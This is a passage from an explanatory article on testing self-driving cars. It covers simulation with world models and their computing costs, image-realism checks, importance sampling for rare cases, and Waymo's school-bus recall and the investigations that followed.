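Outsiders can't yet judge how well Waymo's model works. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the model. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds no existing benchmark adequate for judging world models in safety-critical uses.

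### Comparison and cost

| Method | What it can vary | Can the car react? | Sensors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shifts (Amos-Binks and Gilpin) | The colours of a photographed sign | No | One camera image | Very low: up to 30 steps with a small classifier |
| Steered diffusion (Zarei and colleagues) | Everything around a photographed object | No | One camera image | Low per image, but most images cause no failure |
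| Reconstruction (NuRec) | Recorded objects and their paths; the car's route, within limits | Yes, close to the recorded route | Cameras; lidar in some similar systems | A recorded drive and a separate fitting process for each scene, then cheap to run |
| OmniDreams (NVIDIA) | Weather, light, layout and route; added objects | Yes, about every half second with four cameras | Cameras | High: several data-centre chips for four cameras in real time |
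| Waymo World Model | The same, plus whole scenes from a prompt or an ordinary video | Yes | Cameras and lidar | No figures; a cheaper version exists for long scenes |
| GAIA-3 (Wayve) | The car's path through a recorded drive, among other things | Its path can differ from the recording | Several cameras in GAIA-2 | No running costs given; 15 billion parameters |

NVIDIA acknowledges that OmniDreams needs much more computing power than reconstruction does. On one of the company's GB300 data-centre chips, it generates 68 frames a second for a single camera but only 12 for each of four cameras. With four cameras, using four chips raises the rate to 48 frames a second per camera, and using sixteen raises it to 105. One chip therefore takes about 48 seconds to generate a 20-second scene with four cameras. Generating 10,000 such scenes would take about 134 hours, not counting the driving model,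 which a large developer can easily afford.

Waymo couldn't generate all of its simulated driving with a world model. At an average of 30 mph, its 20 billion simulated miles come to about 670 million hours. At OmniDreams' single-chip speed, generating four-camera images for all of those hours would take about 184,000 chips running for a year. For now, developers have good reason to simulate most miles with methods that need less computing and use world models only for scenes they have chosen.

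## Are generated rare cases realistic, and does testing or training on them help?

A developer that can generate thousands of unusual scenes still has to work out what it means when the car fails in one of them. Asking whether a scene is realistic combines four questions:

- Could the scene occur?
- Would the car's sensors record it like this?
- How often does it occur?
- What should the car do in it?

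A generated scene can be realistic in some ways but not in others. A driver filmed a truck carrying traffic lights, so such a scene is possible, and a car behind the truck should keep moving with the traffic. But a generated version might show the lights lit when they were off on the real truck, and a developer can't tell from a single clip how many such trucks are on the road.

| Check | Could it occur? | Would sensors record it like this? | How often does it occur? | What should the car do? |
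|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and legal rules, such as where a bin may stand | Partly | No | No | No |
| People looking at the picture | Partly | Obvious flaws only | No | Partly |
| The same detector on matching real and generated images | No | Yes, for that detector | No | No |
| Staging the scene on a track | Shows that it is physically possible | Yes | No | No |
| Searching a fleet's recordings | Yes, if the search finds one | Yes | Roughly | Shows what drivers did |
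| Traffic law and expert drivers | No | No | No | Yes |

Fleet recordings help with all four questions, but they contain only scenes that cars have already encountered, and generators are most useful for scenes that no car has encountered. Comparing generated images with real ones has the same limitation. A developer has no real recording to compare with the tornado that Waymo's world model generated, so it has to assume that a generator accurate on ordinary streets is also accurate on strange ones.

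### What image-similarity scores measure

Researchers sometimes support a claim of realism with a similarity score. The structural similarity index measure (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch. If two matching patches, x and y, have mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_xy, then:

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the result stable in dark or flat patches. Identical pictures score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a trained network and measures the distance between their features, so identical pictures score 0.

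SSIM and LPIPS scores both depend on the picture chosen for comparison. Zarei and colleagues used a diffusion model to replace the surroundings of a photographed car, then compared 76 generated pictures with the original photo. SSIM averaged 0.23 and LPIPS 0.64. These are poor matches, as expected when the method replaces everything except the car. A real photo of the same car in fog would also score badly against the original, and so would the car pasted onto random dots.

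The team found no significant difference in these scores between pictures that caused a detection failure and pictures that didn't. They take this as support for the view that the failing pictures aren't much less realistic than the others. The check is weak because it shows only that both groups differ from the original by similar amounts. The paper's overall failure rate also suggests that only about five of the 76 pictures caused failures, and with so few, only a large difference would have been significant.

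A high SSIM score wouldn't be reassuring either. Suppose the brightness in a patch has a standard deviation of 40 on a 0–255 scale, and an attacker raises half the pixels by 2 and lowers the rest by 2, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. The mean stays the same, the covariance between the original and altered patches is 1,600, and the variance rises from 1,600 to 1,604, so SSIM is still about 0.999. Changes no larger than this have reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero.

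Similarity scores can detect when a generated copy of a scene is blurred or distorted, but that is a small part of judging whether sensors would record the scene that way. They don't measure whether the scene occurs, how often, or how a car should respond.

### A hidden attack in a natural-looking picture

When a generator uses a detector's errors as guidance, its images may cause the detector to fail for reasons that have little to do with the visible scene. Suppose it produces a foggy road on which the detector misses a white car. The fog may have lowered the contrast until the car was hard to find, in which case real fog could cause the same failure. Or the generated fog may contain a faint pattern that raises this detector's loss and that real fog would never produce. The two images could look the same to a person.

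The diffusion model restricts the search but still leaves a lot of freedom. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-by-512 picture into 16,384 values, and many small changes to them can add up just as they do in a pixel attack. The cause of a failure matters because more images of fog might fix a problem with contrast, while a hidden pattern is mainly a concern if someone might attack the car.

Four tests help to tell the two apart:

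- **Other detectors.** A developer can run detectors with different designs and training data on the picture. If most of them miss the car, the visible scene is the more likely cause. This isn't conclusive, because an engineered pattern can fool networks it wasn't made for, and a natural example may fool only one.
- **Re-rendering.** The developer can generate the scene again from the same description, with fresh noise and no steering, or rebuild it in a simulator. If the detector misses the car in 30 of 50 new versions, the fog probably matters. If it misses the car in one of 50, the failure probably came from details peculiar to the first picture.
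- **Small edits.** Cropping, blurring or compressing a picture often destroys a delicate pattern and leaves the scene intact. But natural mistakes can be delicate too, as the cropping results in *Natural Jammers* showed.
- **A staged scene.** The developer can park a white car in real fog on a closed road and record it with the self-driving car's own camera. A pattern that existed only in the generated pixels won't be there.

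Staging a scene is the most direct test but also the most expensive, so it makes sense to use the other tests to choose which failures to stage.

Zarei and colleagues edited their failing pictures, for example by recolouring the car, which in effect tested whether the failures would survive small changes. They did in the examples shown, so a pattern tied to exact pixel values is a less likely cause. But each edit started from the failing picture, and the video program used that picture as an anchor for the later frames, so part of a hidden pattern could have carried over. The team reports no tests with a second detector or a staged scene.

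They also mapped the areas that most influenced the detector in a sample of car pictures where it failed. These areas included the road in about 61% of the pictures and an unnatural object in only about 4%, so obvious flaws probably caused few of the failures. The maps can't show whether the road's visible appearance or a faint pattern in it misled the detector.

TrashFuzz largely avoids this problem, because it only rearranges ordinary objects and doesn't follow a detector's gradient.

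### Weighting a failure by how often the case occurs

A search or a generator deliberately tests rare cases far more often than a car would meet them, so the raw share of failed tests isn't a failure rate for the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

w = p / q

Here p is how often the case occurs in real drives, and q is how often it occurs in the tests. To estimate the real failure rate, a developer adds up the weights of the failed tests and divides the sum by the total number of tests.

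Suppose a car meets a flooded junction in one drive in a million, but one test in ten includes one. Each test with a flooded junction then has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001. If 40 of 1,000 tests fail at a flooded junction, flooded junctions add 40 × 0.00001 / 1,000 failures per drive, or 0.4 per million drives. Multiplying the failure rate by the real frequency gives the same answer, since about 100 of the tests included a flooded junction, 40% of those failed, and 40% of one in a million is 0.4 per million.

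The developer chooses q but has to estimate p. If its fleet has met one flooded junction in a million drives, the true frequency could plausibly be from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million. The estimate of 0.4 failures per million drives then ranges from 0.01 to 2.2. The tests add much less uncertainty, since 40 failures in 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of roughly 30% to 50%. Better records of how often flooded junctions occur would therefore improve the estimate much more than another 10,000 simulations.

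If the fleet has never encountered the case, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 3 occurrences per million drives, which means at most about 1.2 failures per million. But the formula fails when q is zero, meaning that no test contains the scene. Such a scene adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs on the road, so weighting doesn't turn a closed-world test into an open-world one.

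Weights also keep a dramatic but extremely unlikely failure from taking priority over a common one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite research in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing shouldn't focus mainly on rare edge cases. This is a fair warning against testing only exotic events, such as elephants and tornadoes. It doesn't show that rare cases in Koopman's sense are unimportant, because a scene that looks ordinary to a crash investigator may still be rare in the car's training data.

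### The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built a simulator that uses such weights. They first used recordings of drivers in Michigan to calculate how often people brake, accelerate or change lane in a given situation. A simulator that draws every manoeuvre from those frequencies produces normal traffic, in which crashes are rare. Neither of the two driving models they tested crashed in 2,000 kilometres of this traffic.

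The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment changes only a few of these manoeuvres. It works as follows:

1. Once a second, the program considers every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make. It multiplies how often real drivers make that manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the test car.
2. It adds up these products for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total.
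3. It draws that vehicle's next manoeuvre from a mixture of normal and dangerous behaviour. All the other vehicles drive normally.
4. It multiplies the weight of the run by p/q for that manoeuvre. If a real driver would cut in once in 1,000 such moments and the program makes it happen half the time, the factor is 0.002.

The program changed only 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres made by nearby vehicles. The table shows how far each model had to drive with each method before the team could estimate its crash rate to the same precision.

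| Driving model | Miles between crashes | Test miles in normal traffic | Test miles in adjusted traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard model of driver behaviour | 513,000 | 10.9 million | 22,000 |
| Trained neural network | 1.54 million | 35 million | 5,800 |

The method cut the required driving by factors of about 500 and 6,000, and its estimates matched those from normal traffic. This reduction makes it practical to repeat the whole test after a software update.

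The saving applies to the behaviour of other traffic. The program can make a car cut in more often, but it never gives that car an unusual load, such as traffic lights. Its driving data came from highways in dry weather and daylight. Liu and colleagues describe a newer version that also produces red-light violations, left-turn conflicts and roundabout conflicts. They aim to test the decisions of a system that is "functionally sufficient and free of errors", so the method isn't meant to find a car that mistakes bins for pedestrians.

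Even for ordinary traffic, p is hard to establish because driving recordings contain too few dangerous moments. Liu and colleagues therefore give each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjust these chances until the mix of crash types matches real crash statistics. A developer would struggle to do this for natural adversarial examples, since crash statistics are unlikely to have a category for strange cargo or misleading reflections.

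*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) applies importance sampling to perception errors instead. It simulates two cars that start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h, uses a statistical model of when the detector misses the obstacle ahead, and adapts the sampling towards errors that cause crashes. One baseline gives the detector a 50% chance of missing the obstacle at every step, which probably causes many crashes, but through very unlikely sequences of misses. Suppose a real detector independently missed one frame in 100. A crash caused by ten misses in a row would then have a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)^10, or about 10⁻¹⁷, and would add almost nothing to the estimate. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the error model matters as much as the sampling. Like the search by Sadeghi and colleagues, this approach doesn't identify street scenes that would cause the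 errors.

### Adding generated scenes to training

Developers can also train on generated scenes, hoping that a car trained on many artificial floods will recognise a real one. A fair experiment would train the same detector on three sets of data: the original real images, those images plus generated rare scenes, and those images plus the same number of extra real ones. The third set is needed because a gain from adding generated scenes could come simply from having more data. The experiment would then test each version on real rare scenes that none of them had trained on, and on ordinary scenes to check whether the detector had become worse at everyday driving.

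In the digital-twin experiment by Lim and colleagues, a detector trained on generated images performed nearly as well as one trained on real images. This suggests that generated images can carry most of the useful information when real ones are scarce. But the generated images replaced the real ones instead of adding to them, so the comparison doesn't measure what generated rare scenes would add to a large real collection.

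Other results suggest caution about training on generated cases. Flaws in Chen and Kuo's simulated cars affected what their detector learned. Training on part of ImageNet-A didn't clearly help with the rest, so even real hard cases may teach a network little about different ones. In *Natural Jammers*, adversarial training introduced more natural mistakes than it corrected, and images guided by a detector's loss resemble the altered photos used in that kind of training. Zarei and colleagues suggest using their pictures to improve detectors but report no retraining experiment.

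Adding too many rare scenes to the training data can also make a detector worse on other scenes. Suppose a dark, shiny patch appears in 80% of scenes with deep water and in 1% of scenes without it. If one real scene in 10,000 has deep water, fewer than 1% of real scenes with a shiny patch have deep water. If a developer adds generated floods until they make up a tenth of the training data, 90% of the training scenes with a patch have deep water. A detector that learned only from this cue would make the car brake on many harmless wet roads.

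The developer can correct for this by giving the generated floods less weight in training, using the same p/q. With full correction, though, the floods would again have very little influence on the network. Some extra caution may be worthwhile when a missed flood is much more dangerous than a needless stop. That is a choice about how the car should behave, and the developer should make it deliberately and measure the false alarms.

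### Waymo and the school buses

School buses are a real-world test of whether a developer can fix a case it already knows about. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The buses are common and the rule is well known, so developers could identify this case without a generator.

In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely installed software that used a new method to predict what other road users intend to do. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA that December, Waymo says it designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat a car that was yielding to a bus as blocking it, so the car set off again.

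By this account, the cars detected the buses but failed at prediction and at choosing what to do, because the software prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo reversed that priority in an update installed between 5 and 17 November, along with other improvements to behaviour around school buses. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

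The Austin school district in Texas kept recording violations, and its lawyer wrote on 20 November that five had happened since Waymo's 5 November letter about the update. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the installation took until 17 November. Violations after that date are stronger evidence that the remedy was incomplete. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

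The district had also tried to help by providing a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers in early December for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Waymo said it met the district that month to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed.

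That doesn't prove the data were useless, since a developer still has to train on new data, check the result and install it. The data may also have been a poor match for the fault. More examples of flashing lights could help a car recognise an active bus, but they wouldn't directly correct software that wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus, because that classification would depend on how vehicles were positioned and moving in traffic.

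One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. On 12 January, in clear daylight in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

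The car correctly stopped and requested help. Its question suggests that its perception of the lights was uncertain, so better perception might have made the call unnecessary. But a person made the decisive error, and the November change in priorities couldn't have prevented it. Koopman warns about this kind of error, in which the car can't detect that the answer is wrong.

Another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will also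 try to determine what caused the incidents.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but its weight as evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars have met since then. By the rule of three, the upper limit would be one violation per 1,000 buses if they met 3,000 without a violation, but one per 100 if they met only 300. Schools close for much of the summer, which reduces these encounters, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

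A fair test of Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers would also divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, presumably nearly all by people, but the city has far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

### Is end-to-end learning to blame?

Koopman suggests why retraining might not remove a fault like this. End-to-end learning makes it easier to get sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start. But if the network learns something bad, engineers may not be able to find a rule to correct. They then have to work out which new training data would change the behaviour, which can be arduous. He calls this speculation and writes that the question is still open.

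Waymo's account of the original fault doesn't depend on that explanation. Its engineers traced the behaviour to a change in prediction and a conflict between two priorities. Tracing a fault this way is easier in a system with identifiable parts, and Waymo says it doesn't use a pure end-to-end design. Still, the fault appeared because new predictions interacted badly with a feature that had worked before, and Waymo trains parts of its system together. Koopman's concern could therefore apply in a weaker form, in which a change that improves one behaviour damages another that nobody thought to retest.

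A simpler explanation is that "passing a stopped school bus" may cover several different failures. The software might wrongly judge that the car is in the way, it might fail to recognize the bus's lights, or a remote assistant might give the wrong answer. Fixing the first would leave the other two. Koopman's conjecture would become more plausible if NHTSA found that the original school bus fault survived the update. If the later bus incidents had unrelated causes, Waymo may have fixed the fault it described but not the others. The return of closed-lane entries after Waymo's June freeway update could also reflect several different failures.
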